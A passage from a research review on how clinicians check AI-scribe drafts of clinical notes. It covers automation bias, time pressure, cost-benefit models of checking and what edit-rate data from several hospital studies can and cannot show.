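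Trust may lead people to check less, but checking less could also increase trust, because people who check less find fewer errors. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises another possibility, that in everyday chatbot use checking is a routine largely separate from trust. A doctor might check every letter out of habit while expecting nearly all of them to be right. The correlation in the survey is too weak to rule this out for many respondents.

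Users who had encountered a clinically relevant error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for those who hadn't. Encountering an error may make people more careful, as the psychiatric clinician hoped, but it is equally possible that careful people find more errors.

All these figures are self-reported, and staff may overstate how carefully they check. The survey covered one centre at one time, and only 46% of those invited returned a questionnaire. Staff interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The link between trust and checking rests on 56 people, and the researchers treated it as exploratory.

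### Doubt about one's own memory

Reviewers who are unsure of what they remember may defer to the draft. Jones and colleagues found that students were more likely to adopt the AI's answer when they were less sure of their own. In the experiment without feedback, each extra 10 percentage points of initial confidence reduced the odds of switching by about 24%.

Students switched to the AI's answer less often when they were confident in their own, but many still switched. In one experiment, on questions where average confidence was 23%, about 89% of students switched. In another, on questions that students had answered correctly with 95% confidence, between 38% and 48% of those who had a conversation and no feedback gave up their correct answer.

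These studies used reasoning puzzles, which are different from remembering what a patient said ten minutes ago. A draft might be less likely to override a vivid memory than an intuition about physics, but this might not be true for the memory of one consultation among twenty. None of the studies asked clinicians how well they remembered a visit and then gave them a wrong draft of it, which would be the obvious test.

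One physician in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* assumed that the AI scribe accurately recorded consultations in languages the physician did not speak, and so could not check those records.

The results for inexperienced radiologists also fit this explanation, since people new to a job have less reason to trust their own judgement. However, experienced radiologists are also better at reading images, and the experiments did not separate the effects of skill and confidence.

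### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is often a choice. They say people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, perhaps without realizing it, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worth it.

In five studies, 731 people recruited online had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI gave only its answer, people accepted more wrong answers on medium-sized mazes than on small ones, where checking took little effort. On the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's proposed route was drawn on the maze, because they could see where it went through a wall. Writing out the same route as "left, up, right" did not help, since following the directions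 took about as much work as solving the maze.

In a small exploratory test, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

Each maze had a single right answer, and almost nothing was at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether the results extend to high-stakes work or to AI-generated text. But the comparison of drawn and written routes is relevant to notes because a transcript, like a written route, contains the evidence in a form that takes a long time to use.

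Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, express a similar trade-off mathematically. In a simplified form, checking a statement is worthwhile when

p × d × H > c

where p is the chance that the statement is wrong, d is the chance that a check would find the error, H is the harm avoided by correcting it (less the cost of the correction), and c is the cost of the time spent checking.

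The chest-tightness note lists 5 mg of amlodipine. Suppose, using invented figures, that one drafted dose in 50 is wrong, that checking the transcript would catch nine in ten errors, and that a wrong dose does harm equivalent to an hour of the doctor's time. The expected benefit of a check is 0.02 × 0.9 × 3,600 seconds, or about 65 seconds. Finding the passage takes ten seconds, so the doctor should check. The note also records that the tightness began two weeks ago. If an error there would do harm equivalent to only five minutes of the doctor's time and the other figures are the same, the expected benefit is about five seconds, so the doctor can reasonably skip that check.

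Whether a check seems worthwhile depends on the doctor's own estimates. After a long run of apparently clean drafts, the doctor may put the chance of a wrong dose at one in 500. The expected benefit of checking then drops to about six seconds, and the check no longer seems worthwhile, even though the drafts are as unreliable as before. Fluent wording could also lower the doctor's estimate of the chance of an error. A doctor who doubts their own memory will think a check from memory is less likely to catch an error, and one who values the tool mainly for saving time will give more weight to the time a check takes.

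Whether a reviewer checks a draft also depends on who suffers the harm from an error. If a wrong dose causes 60 minutes' worth of harm, but 55 of those minutes fall on the patient and the hospital, a doctor who counts only their own five will skip the check. Huang and colleagues show with their model that skipping checks can be rational for an unbiased worker yet leave the institution worse off. Workers who are poor at spotting errors gain the least from checking, so they may check least. This result is theoretical and holds only so far as workers behave as the model assumes.

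The cost-benefit account does not explain every case of overreliance. The nurse who trusted the dispensing cabinet's screen had already noticed that it conflicted with the medication record, so the laborious part of the check was over. The account also does not explain how people form their estimates, and the students without feedback trusted an assistant that was always wrong as much as one that was always right.

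### Selective checking or complacency

A reviewer who skips some checks may be working sensibly if those checks aren't worth the time. Stoiacovici and colleagues say of their own survey results that experienced users may concentrate on the passages they consider error-prone and skim the rest. The results can't distinguish this from complacency because the survey recorded a single percentage for each person, covering everything from discharge summaries to translations.

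This defence has considerable merit, since few clinicians have time to check every statement in a note. In the census by Fox and colleagues, a third of the surviving errors were invented identities or concerned allergies and medication, so a reviewer who always checked identities, allergies and medication would be using their time well.

Selective checking only works if reviewers know where the errors tend to be, and they learn this mainly from the errors they notice. A doctor who never checks the family history will not discover that the AI scribe sometimes records a grandmother's cancer as the mother's. The doctor will go on believing that the family history is safe to skip, because nothing in the daily work will show otherwise.

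Suppose two doctors each check 12 of the 40 statements in a note. One picks out the doses, allergies and symptoms the patient denied, while the other starts at the top and loses concentration after the twelfth statement. Both could truthfully report checking 30% of the note, and both might take two minutes. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know which statements each doctor compared with the source and which statements in the note were wrong.

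| Data | Expected with selective checking | Expected with complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, some in doses and some in minor details | Reviewers find most of the wrong doses and miss more of the minor errors | Reviewers miss many of both |
| Eye tracking, or a log of the source passages reviewers open | Checks concentrate on high-risk statements | Checks tail off, whatever the statements are about |
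| Repeated tests over months with the same error rate | Checking of high-risk statements holds steady | Checking of high-risk statements declines |
| Reviewers learn that an update has made the tool less accurate | Checking increases | Checking changes little |

Dratsch's team planned to use eye tracking to study how radiologists use AI, according to RSNA, and researchers could use the same method to see which lines of a draft a reviewer compares with the transcript. Stoiacovici and colleagues call for studies that measure trust and checking before and after staff adopt a tool, with independent reviewers examining the finished documents. Repeated measurement matters because a doctor might start by sensibly not checking the duration of a symptom and, a year later, have stopped checking doses as well.

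Such tests should also include notes with facts deleted, because a reviewer who picks out the riskiest sentences and checks each one correctly may still miss an omission.

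## What time pressure does to checking

A doctor with a patient waiting may check a draft less well than one with a free half-hour. Time pressure can weaken checking in three ways. Researchers tend to discuss all three as worsening automation bias, but one can occur without the others, and each needs to be measured separately.

| Effect of time pressure | What researchers measure | Example in the chest-tightness note |
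|---|---|---|
| People accept wrong output more often | The share of wrong outputs accepted | The doctor lets "5 mg" stand, but would have caught it with more time |
| Accepted errors are larger | The distance between the final answer and the truth | The draft calls mild pain "severe". An unhurried doctor settles on "moderate", a hurried one leaves "severe" |
| People spend less time on everything | Seconds per item, or how much of the source they look at | The doctor skims the whole note, correct statements included |

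Nearly all the experiments use a single recommendation, such as which medicine to give, so their results do not apply directly to a page of prose.

### Accepting wrong advice more often

The best evidence that hurried people accept more wrong advice comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024). Participants recruited online chose a medicine for each of a series of sick aliens, using the alien's symptoms and a set of rules. In one puzzle, tranquillisers suit an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. Low blood pressure is not among the listed symptoms, so the participant has to infer it from brain fog using another rule. Vitamins would also work but address fewer symptoms, so they earn half a point instead of one.

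An AI recommended a medicine and named the hidden symptom behind the recommendation. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw this advice along with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answers.

Participants under time pressure saw two timers. One counted down the session, and the other counted down 60 seconds for each alien. The second timer turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then ran into negative numbers while participants could keep working. Those who answered before seeing the advice then had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider.

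The second experiment gives the cleaner comparison because each of its 316 participants worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or without any. Overreliance here means the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that matched the participant's final answer.

| Advice | Seconds per puzzle (no timers → timers) | Average score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
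| Shown with the puzzle | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Shown after the participant's own answer | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points but barely changed the average score. Following the AI quickly usually helped, and the benefit from its correct recommendations offset most of the harm from its wrong ones. A hospital that tracked only the average quality of its notes could miss a similar rise in overreliance among its reviewers.

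The AI may not have caused all of the extra matches. Hurried participants made many more mistakes even when they had no advice, and some would have chosen the second-best medicine anyway. Overreliance did not rise under the timers in another group, which received a random mixture of no advice, early advice and late advice (50% without timers, 44% with them).

The earlier experiment, with 159 participants, had a weaker result. Each person worked four five-minute shifts, with the timers on in every other one. When advice came with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

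Those averages may hide an effect that carried over from one shift to the next. Participants who began without timers behaved differently in their next untimed shift, which came after a timed one. By then they worked about as fast as they had under the timers. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learn a quick way of doing the task and keep using it, even if they lose some accuracy. Practice could also explain the speed, since no group did all four shifts untimed. If the habit is real, a doctor who learns to skim drafts during a busy winter might keep skimming them after the workload eases.

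Some people were fairly consistently more overreliant than others. The researchers divided participants into a more overreliant half and a less overreliant half, and in both experiments a person's group early in the session predicted their group later on. In the earlier experiment, behaviour in a timed opening shift predicted behaviour in the other three shifts, but behaviour in an untimed opening shift did not. A relaxed training session might therefore be a poor guide to how someone will check under pressure, although the result for untimed opening shifts is based on 41 people. Personality questionnaires did not reliably predict overreliance.

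Answering before seeing the advice seemed to help the more overreliant participants. In an exploratory analysis of the timed participants who received mixed advice, the more overreliant half scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The less overreliant half did about equally well either way and finished sooner when the advice came first.

### Making larger errors

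In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested 28 people who work with pathology samples, most of them pathologists with over 15 years' experience. Participants looked at an image of tissue and estimated what percentage of its cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. One common method requires at least 25% tumour cells.

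The participants estimated 20 images without help. Two weeks later they estimated the same images with the predictions of a working AI system. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown, after which the screen limited what participants could do.

The researchers counted a reversal as automation bias when someone's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% line and their second estimate followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assisted estimates (about 7%). In another 29 cases, someone followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one. The 7% can't be compared with the overreliance rates in the alien puzzles, because its denominator includes all the images on which the AI was right.

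Time pressure did not change the number of harmful reversals, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. But in those cases, participants' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This is the main evidence that time pressure makes accepted errors larger, and it is weak. Rosbach and colleagues did not test the difference statistically because there were so few cases. A rough calculation from their published averages and spreads suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five.

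They explain the larger errors by saying that hurried experts leaned harder on the AI. The standard measure of this is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI's estimate is 10%, and the pathologist settles on 20%. The weight of advice is (20 − 30) ÷ (10 − 30), or 0.5, so the pathologist has moved halfway to the AI's estimate. A score of 0 means the advice did not change the person's estimate, and 1 means the person adopted the advice completely. The score is negative if the person moves away from the advice, and it is undefined if the advice matches the initial estimate.

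On a modified version of this scale, the experts averaged significantly higher with the countdown (0.54) than without it (0.48), in the statistical sense. In the example, that difference would move the final estimate from 20.4% to 19.2%. If the true figure is 30%, both estimates are on the wrong side of the 25% line, so the countdown would increase the error without changing the number of reversals.

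But it grows by only 1.2 points. Even if the AI and the pathologist disagreed by the full 100 points, a rise of 0.06 in the weight of advice would shift the answer by only six points. The average increase in reliance is therefore too small to explain a gap of more than eight points. Either reliance rose much more in those 19 hurried cases than it did overall, or something else, such as chance, contributed to the gap.

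The modified scale keeps every score between 0 and 1 by using the size of each movement and ignoring its direction, so a movement away from the AI's estimate also counts as reliance. If the pathologist in the example moved from 30% to 35%, away from the AI's 10%, the original formula would give −0.25, but the modified one gives 0.17, which looks like mild reliance. People's estimates of the same image will vary somewhat over two weeks, and time pressure may make them less consistent, so some of the rise could be due to inconsistency. A regression analysis that keeps the direction also gave the AI's prediction more weight under time pressure (0.48 against 0.41). This supports the researchers' interpretation, but they did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

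Experts were about as confident under time pressure as without it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper on what appears to be the same experiment, reports average confidence of 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. Reviewers who slow down only when they feel unsure might therefore not slow down when they need to.

The AI still helped on balance, reducing the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it.

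### Looking at less

Hurried people can also let errors through because they inspect less, even if they trust the machine no more than before. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured inspection directly. Their 45 participants, all novices, looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants saw each image briefly before a grey cover hid all but a small window, which they moved with the mouse. This let the software record how much of each bag they looked at. Some participants had ten seconds per bag and others had five. For half the bags, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether there was a weapon.

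In an experiment where people searched bags for weapons, those with ten seconds judged 90.4% of bags correctly, compared with 83.7% for those with five seconds. People with less time moved the viewing window faster, but they still looked at a smaller area of the bags that had no weapon. Finding a weapon ends the search, but when there is none, the searcher has to decide when to stop. Someone checking an accurate draft has to make the same decision, and hurry probably makes them stop sooner. Part of the fall in accuracy may be an artefact of the scoring, because running out of time counted as an answer of "no weapon".

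The experiment is also relevant to selective checking. Most of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image, so participants could learn where to expect them. With ten seconds, they did equally well wherever the weapon was, but with five they did 4.8 percentage points better when it was in the usual quarter. Likewise, a hurried doctor who expects errors in doses may still catch most of them but miss more errors in the family history.

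The cost-benefit account of checking predicts something similar. A ten-second check of the amlodipine dose had an expected benefit worth about 65 seconds. If a waiting patient makes each second of the doctor's time three times as valuable, the check uses the equivalent of 30 seconds, which is still less than the benefit. Checking the onset of the chest tightness had a benefit of about five seconds, so it was not worthwhile even before the doctor was running late. On this account, moderate hurry should do little harm to the most important checks, provided the doctor has a realistic idea of how often the doses are wrong.

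People may speed up more than they have to, though. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) reports an experiment in which 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, earning 50 cents for each correct answer. When they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the money, they took about 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 when there was no limit. Financial pressure slowed them down instead. When a wrong answer cost them 80 cents, they spent 40% longer on their initial decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. Their accuracy barely changed, perhaps because people are close to guessing on this task however long they take.

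### Why the findings conflict

Several older experiments found that time pressure makes people depend more on automation, which can improve their performance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Hurried participants depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed performance when it was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises Rice and Keller (2009), who found that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried people complied with it and did at least as well as the aid.

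That benefit matters little when someone is reviewing a draft. A reviewer who accepts everything will not spoil correct statements, but the signed note will contain every error in the draft.

In other experiments, time pressure either did not increase dependence or reduced it. In the luggage experiment with the moving window, time pressure lowered accuracy by about as much with the aid as without it. Rieger and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies imposed much stronger time pressure, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid. Their own participants also had good reason not to follow it, since they judged 88.3% of bags correctly without the aid and 86.3% with it.

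In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more when they had more time for the final decision. The effect of having less time to study the problem depended on the task.

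Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's suggestion may explain much of the disagreement. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, people had already answered when the suggestion appeared, so anyone who ran out of time would keep their own answer. If the AI's answer comes first, a person who runs out of time is more likely to keep that one. Hurry could therefore make people stick with whichever answer came first, which would raise reliance on the AI when its answer is shown first and lower it when people answer first. Consistent with this, *Deciding Fast and Slow*, a paper on anchoring by Rastogi and colleagues, reports that giving people more time reduced the influence of the AI's answer.

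*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two luggage-screening experiments, with 4.5 or 9 seconds per image, that tested giving the aid's advice before or after the person's own inspection. Time pressure harmed performance with or without the aid when the advice came first, but only without the aid when the advice came afterwards. This fits the alien puzzles, where time pressure raised overreliance most clearly when the advice came first.

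The hotel review results fit less well. Participants always made their own judgement before seeing the advice, so sticking with that judgement under time pressure should have helped them resist wrong advice. Instead, when the AI's advice came with an explanation, the time limit made people worse at both accepting correct advice and resisting wrong advice, especially when ChatGPT had written the explanation. Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried people relied more on the AI, and one participant described doing so, but greater reliance alone would also have led people to accept more of the correct advice. The results look more as if people became worse at telling good advice from bad.

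The explanations may have contributed. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify whatever label the classifier gave, so a review could get a plausible explanation for either label. Participants needed time to recognize when an explanation supported a wrong label, and staff might similarly need time to spot errors in a well-written clinical note.

Time pressure can still worsen people's decisions when they have better information about the automation. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Showing them more about the automation's reasoning improved their decisions, but they still did worse with 12 seconds than with 25.

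### From single answers to drafted notes

A brief literature search found no experiment that gave people different amounts of time to check AI-drafted prose and counted the errors they missed, though one may exist. The residents who edited hospital summaries for Small and colleagues all had the same three minutes, so that study cannot show what more time would have done. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) has the same limitation, because its participants always had 15 seconds to look for a wrong word in a short description of an image. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people who took longer than 34 seconds over a text judged its truth correctly 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster readers. But participants chose their own pace, and the slower readers may have been more careful in general.

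*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports the closest experiment with prose, in which 393 people had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay based on seven documents. They played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle claims over water it had contaminated. In a pilot without a time limit, people had taken about 20 minutes. A chatbot that could draw on all the documents was available for the first third of the time, for the last third, throughout, or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for fabrications and other faults.

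| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who got it only at the end. With 30 minutes the order reversed, although no single difference among the four 30-minute groups was statistically significant.

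When they had 30 minutes instead of 10, people who started without the chatbot opened many more of the source documents while writing, but those who had it from the start opened only slightly more. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout opened an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for people who never had it. Those who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of what the documents said.

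If reviewers behave the same way, giving them more time will not be enough to make them go back to the source. The comparison is loose, however, because these participants were writing their own essays and had no draft to approve. In their own tests, Zhi and colleagues also found no cases where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so participants may have had few errors to catch.

Of the three effects, spending less time on everything is the most likely to carry over to clinical notes, because it follows from arithmetic. If comparing a statement with the transcript takes ten seconds, a doctor can check 12 of a note's 40 statements in two minutes, or six in one minute. If errors are equally likely in every statement, even perfect checking would find 30% of them in two minutes and 15% in one. The doctor with less time misses more errors, even without trusting the draft any more than before.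 Checking from memory is faster, and choosing the riskiest statements improves the odds of finding errors, but time still limits how many statements the doctor can check.

Hurried reviewers probably also accept more of the wrong statements they do consider. They see the AI's draft before giving an answer of their own, and time pressure did the most harm under that arrangement in the alien puzzle and luggage experiments. A clinician who was in the room can compare the draft with their memory of the visit, but usually hasn't written that memory down first, as people in the answer-first experiments had to do with their answers. The rise from 41% to 59% comes from the alien puzzles, and the evidence includes no equivalent figure for notes.

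The finding about larger errors is the least useful here, because a tumour percentage can be wrong by 5 points or by 50, while a doctor checking the amlodipine dose either corrects it or leaves it at 5 mg. Anchoring could still affect matters of degree, such as how severe a pain was or how likely a diagnosis is. A hurried reviewer may change the draft's wording too little in these cases.

Countdowns are also a poor imitation of a busy clinic. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' time pressure comes from the number of cases they must get through, with no fixed limit on each one. A doctor with a full waiting room can spend five minutes on a worrying note and run late, or sign it unread to catch up.

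## What editing records show about when checking stops

A signed note looks the same whether the doctor read every line of the draft and found nothing wrong or signed it unread. Hospitals therefore have to rely on indirect signs of whether staff still check drafts. If they keep both the draft and the signed note, they can calculate the edit rate (the share of words changed) and the share of drafts accepted unchanged. Computer logs can show how long a note was open and whether the reviewer opened the source. A more demanding method is to plant errors in drafts and see whether reviewers find them.

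All of these measures can mislead.

| Measure | How a careful reviewer can look careless | How a careless reviewer can look careful |
|---|---|---|
| Edit rate | Reads everything and corrects one dose | Rewrites sentences for style and compares none with the source |
| Drafts accepted unchanged | Reads a correct draft and signs it | Adds a stock phrase to every draft |
| Time on the note | Checks quickly from a fresh memory | Spends ten minutes shortening the text |
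| Sources opened | Checks from memory and opens nothing | Opens the transcript but barely reads it |
| Planted errors found | Has no real visit to remember, because the patient is invented | Recognises the test and checks harder than usual |

Planted errors come closest to measuring verification, because the tester knows which statements are wrong, but they are also the hardest to use. An error planted in a real patient's draft could stay in the record if the reviewer misses it, so the tester has to intercept the note before anyone acts on it. People who see errors as often as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment did may also behave differently from people who seldom see one. Small tests are also imprecise. If a doctor finds eight of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the doctor's true detection rate is about 44% to 97%.

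Most of the published evidence uses the measures that are easier to collect, and two studies show why these need careful interpretation. In one of them, *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors revised AI-written answers to patients' questions. They said they often left the text alone if it was "not completely wrong", even when the advice differed from their own practice. A doctor may therefore have noticed a passage and disagreed with it, but left it unchanged.

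Editing does not guarantee a better note. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewed notes and patient messages from simulated consultations, some by an AI system and some by clinicians. They thought 40% of the items gave them a clinically significant reason to edit. But independent evaluators who compared edited and unedited notes found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans. Many edits shortened the text, which may help the next reader without making the note more accurate.

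### Errors and edits in the UC Davis pilot

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot that collected both error ratings and edit data. Thirty-one physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. All had volunteered, and most worked in family practice or internal medicine. Some used the scribe for only ten notes, and one used it for 809.

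The health system asked each physician to rate 20 drafts. Most rated fewer, and together they rated 356. They recorded any omission, fabrication, bias or "accidental inclusion", which meant something from the visit that the draft reported wrongly or attributed to the wrong person. They then scored each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm).

Physicians gave a score of 4 or 5 to at least one error in 19 of the drafts (5.3%). One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the physician had not proposed. Another wrongly said that the patient had diabetes. Physicians had no concerns about 242 drafts (68%).

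The 5.3% covers only errors that the physicians noticed, so the true share could be higher. They rated their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, and nobody checked their ratings against the transcripts. Because they had volunteered to look for errors, they probably read more closely than usual, and they may catch fewer in routine work.

The edit data came from the scribe's supplier, which could provide figures for only 960 individual notes. It used this formula:

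share retained = 1 − (words added + words substituted + words deleted) ÷ words in the signed note

The share changed is the number of word-level edits divided by the number of words in the signed note. Suppose the draft about the woman with chest tightness has 300 words. The doctor adds 20 words about her tender breastbone, deletes 30 words of repetition and replaces 8 others. That makes 58 edits in a signed note of 290 words, so the share changed is 58 ÷ 290, or 20%. If the doctor had only corrected the amlodipine dose from 5 mg to 10 mg, the share changed would be 1 ÷ 300, or 0.3%, even though that is the most important correction in the note.

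The formula can also give a figure above 100% when a doctor cuts a lot. Deleting 200 of the 300 words gives 200 ÷ 100, or 200% changed. In their study of hospital summaries, Small and colleagues instead divided the number of characters changed by the length of the longer version. Their method would give about 67% for the same cut and can never exceed 100%, so their editing figures are not directly comparable with those from UC Davis.

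Among the 960 notes, the median share changed was 9.0%, and the middle half of notes fell between 2.5% and 21.9%. Physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Editing rates alone don't show how carefully physicians check their notes. The physician at 1.9% may see patients with simple problems and state every finding aloud, while the one at 69.3% may dislike the software's prose. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes, compared with 8.3% in family practice, yet they gave a perfect quality score to all 26 drafts they rated. The 34.4% figure comes from 21 notes, which may not be the ones they rated, so this is only weak evidence that heavy editing can reflect taste or a specialty's habits rather than errors in the drafts.

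The pilot did not match the edits to the errors, so nobody knows whether the 143 unedited notes contained any serious errors. If serious errors were as common in those notes as in the rated drafts, about eight would have had one. If physicians left the notes unedited because they had read them and found them correct, the number would be close to zero. The UC Davis team says it is now studying how well the supplier's figures correlate with physicians' ratings, and suggests watching for changes in the share of notes that physicians edit heavily or leave alone.

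### What clinicians change and why

The content of edits is more informative than word counts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts and signed notes from 200 encounters at the University of California, Irvine, involving 73 clinicians, 33 specialties and two commercial AI scribes. They grouped the changes into 713 edits, each covering one or more neighbouring sentences, and gave each edit one or more labels for what it altered.

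Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Clinicians made purely verbal changes much less often, swapping everyday words for medical ones, or the reverse, in 7.2% of edits and changing abbreviations in 4.5%. In one draft, the patient was taking "one pump" of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, twice a day, and the clinician changed the dose to 500 mg.

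Guo and colleagues sorted the edits into five broad kinds:

- correcting apparent factual discrepancies, such as a hospital admission that was really an emergency department visit
- adding detail that a specialty expects, such as which finger a hand surgeon will operate on
- changing how certain a diagnosis or cause sounds
- turning conversational phrases into standard medical language
- reorganising or shortening the text

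These results weaken the idea that reviewers mostly edit for style, but they can't show how often reviewers check drafts, because the sample included only notes that clinicians had edited. The study also did not establish whether the drafts contained errors or whether the edits were correct. An edit to a medication or diagnosis can add useful detail to a sentence that was already accurate.

Many edits contain information the software never had. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 encounters from an ambient scribe used across the United States, focusing on the assessment and plan section of the notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes had at least one edit that the software's input did not support. The researchers, several of whom work at the scribe company Abridge, wanted to know which edits were safe to train a model on, because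 a model that learned from unsupported edits could start inventing laboratory results.

Adding to a note can improve it, but doesn't show that the doctor checked the statements already there. The doctor who adds the tender breastbone has plainly thought about the visit, which is some evidence of engagement. But a doctor can add examination findings to every note out of habit and never look at the medication list.

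Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, asked 30 Irvine clinicians why they edit. Most had used the AI scribe in more than 50 encounters.

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Making the note more professional and quicker to read | 26 |
| Adding specialty detail and missing information | 25 |
| Meeting billing, legal and evidence requirements | 25 |
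| Protecting the accuracy of the record | 17 |

The reasons for editing overlap, and the table counts the people who mentioned each one, not the edits it prompted. Still, the fewest people mentioned accuracy. A neurosurgeon made sure the history listed enough weeks of physical therapy for the insurer to approve an operation. Another clinician replaced "it's not lupus" with "low suspicion for lupus" as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. Both edits are sensible, but they would raise a clinician's edit rate even if the clinician had checked nothing else. Others had caught serious mistakes, including a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's.

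It is hard to tell from the text alone why a clinician made a note sound more or less certain. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, searched 62,811 pairs of draft and signed note sections for words such as "likely" and "possibly". In the passages that clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections gained hedging where they had none, and 3,135 lost all of theirs. Some of these changes must correct drafts that stated a doctor's guess as fact. Others may just reflect worry about lawsuits. The counts are rough, because the researchers' list of hedging words included "or" and "if", and because the reworded passages were longer on average, which leaves more room for hedges.

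### Adding, cutting and leaving alone

In the emergency department at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne, doctors editing AI-generated drafts added more text than they deleted. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, collected the transcript, draft and final note for 248 patients, seen by 20 doctors who chose to use the tool. The drafts totalled 44,589 words. Doctors added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. They added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero.

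The researchers also used a language model to judge whether each addition was already in the transcript. It judged that 722 of the 872 additions (83%) were, including 147 of the 154 in the section giving the doctor's impression of the case. So the doctors were mostly restoring things that had been said but left out of the draft. Earlier measurements found that reviewers miss many omissions, but these doctors clearly noticed some, probably from memory soon after seeing the patient.

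The study counted only the omissions the doctors corrected, so the number they missed is unknown. They may have made few deletions because the drafts contained few fabrications, or because they were better at noticing gaps than at doubting what was on the page. The word counts are approximate. Adding the new words to the drafts and subtracting the deletions gives 60,455 words, but the paper reports 54,140 in the final notes. At least one author is affiliated with NexusMD.Ai, the software's supplier.

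At Irvine, by contrast, clinicians seem to have mostly condensed wordy drafts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counted everyday and clinical terms in 71,173 pairs of draft and final note sections, and both kinds fell by more than a quarter. Two hospitals could therefore report similar edit rates, one because its scribe writes too much and the other because its scribe writes too little.

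Cho and colleagues also sorted 207 clinicians into three groups by how their edits changed the number of everyday terms.

| Profile | Clinicians | Average change in clinical terms | Sections with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate editors | 175 | −19.2 | 5.5% |
| Heavy editors | 28 | −142.1 | 1.7% |
| Minimal editors | 4 | 0.0 | 100% |

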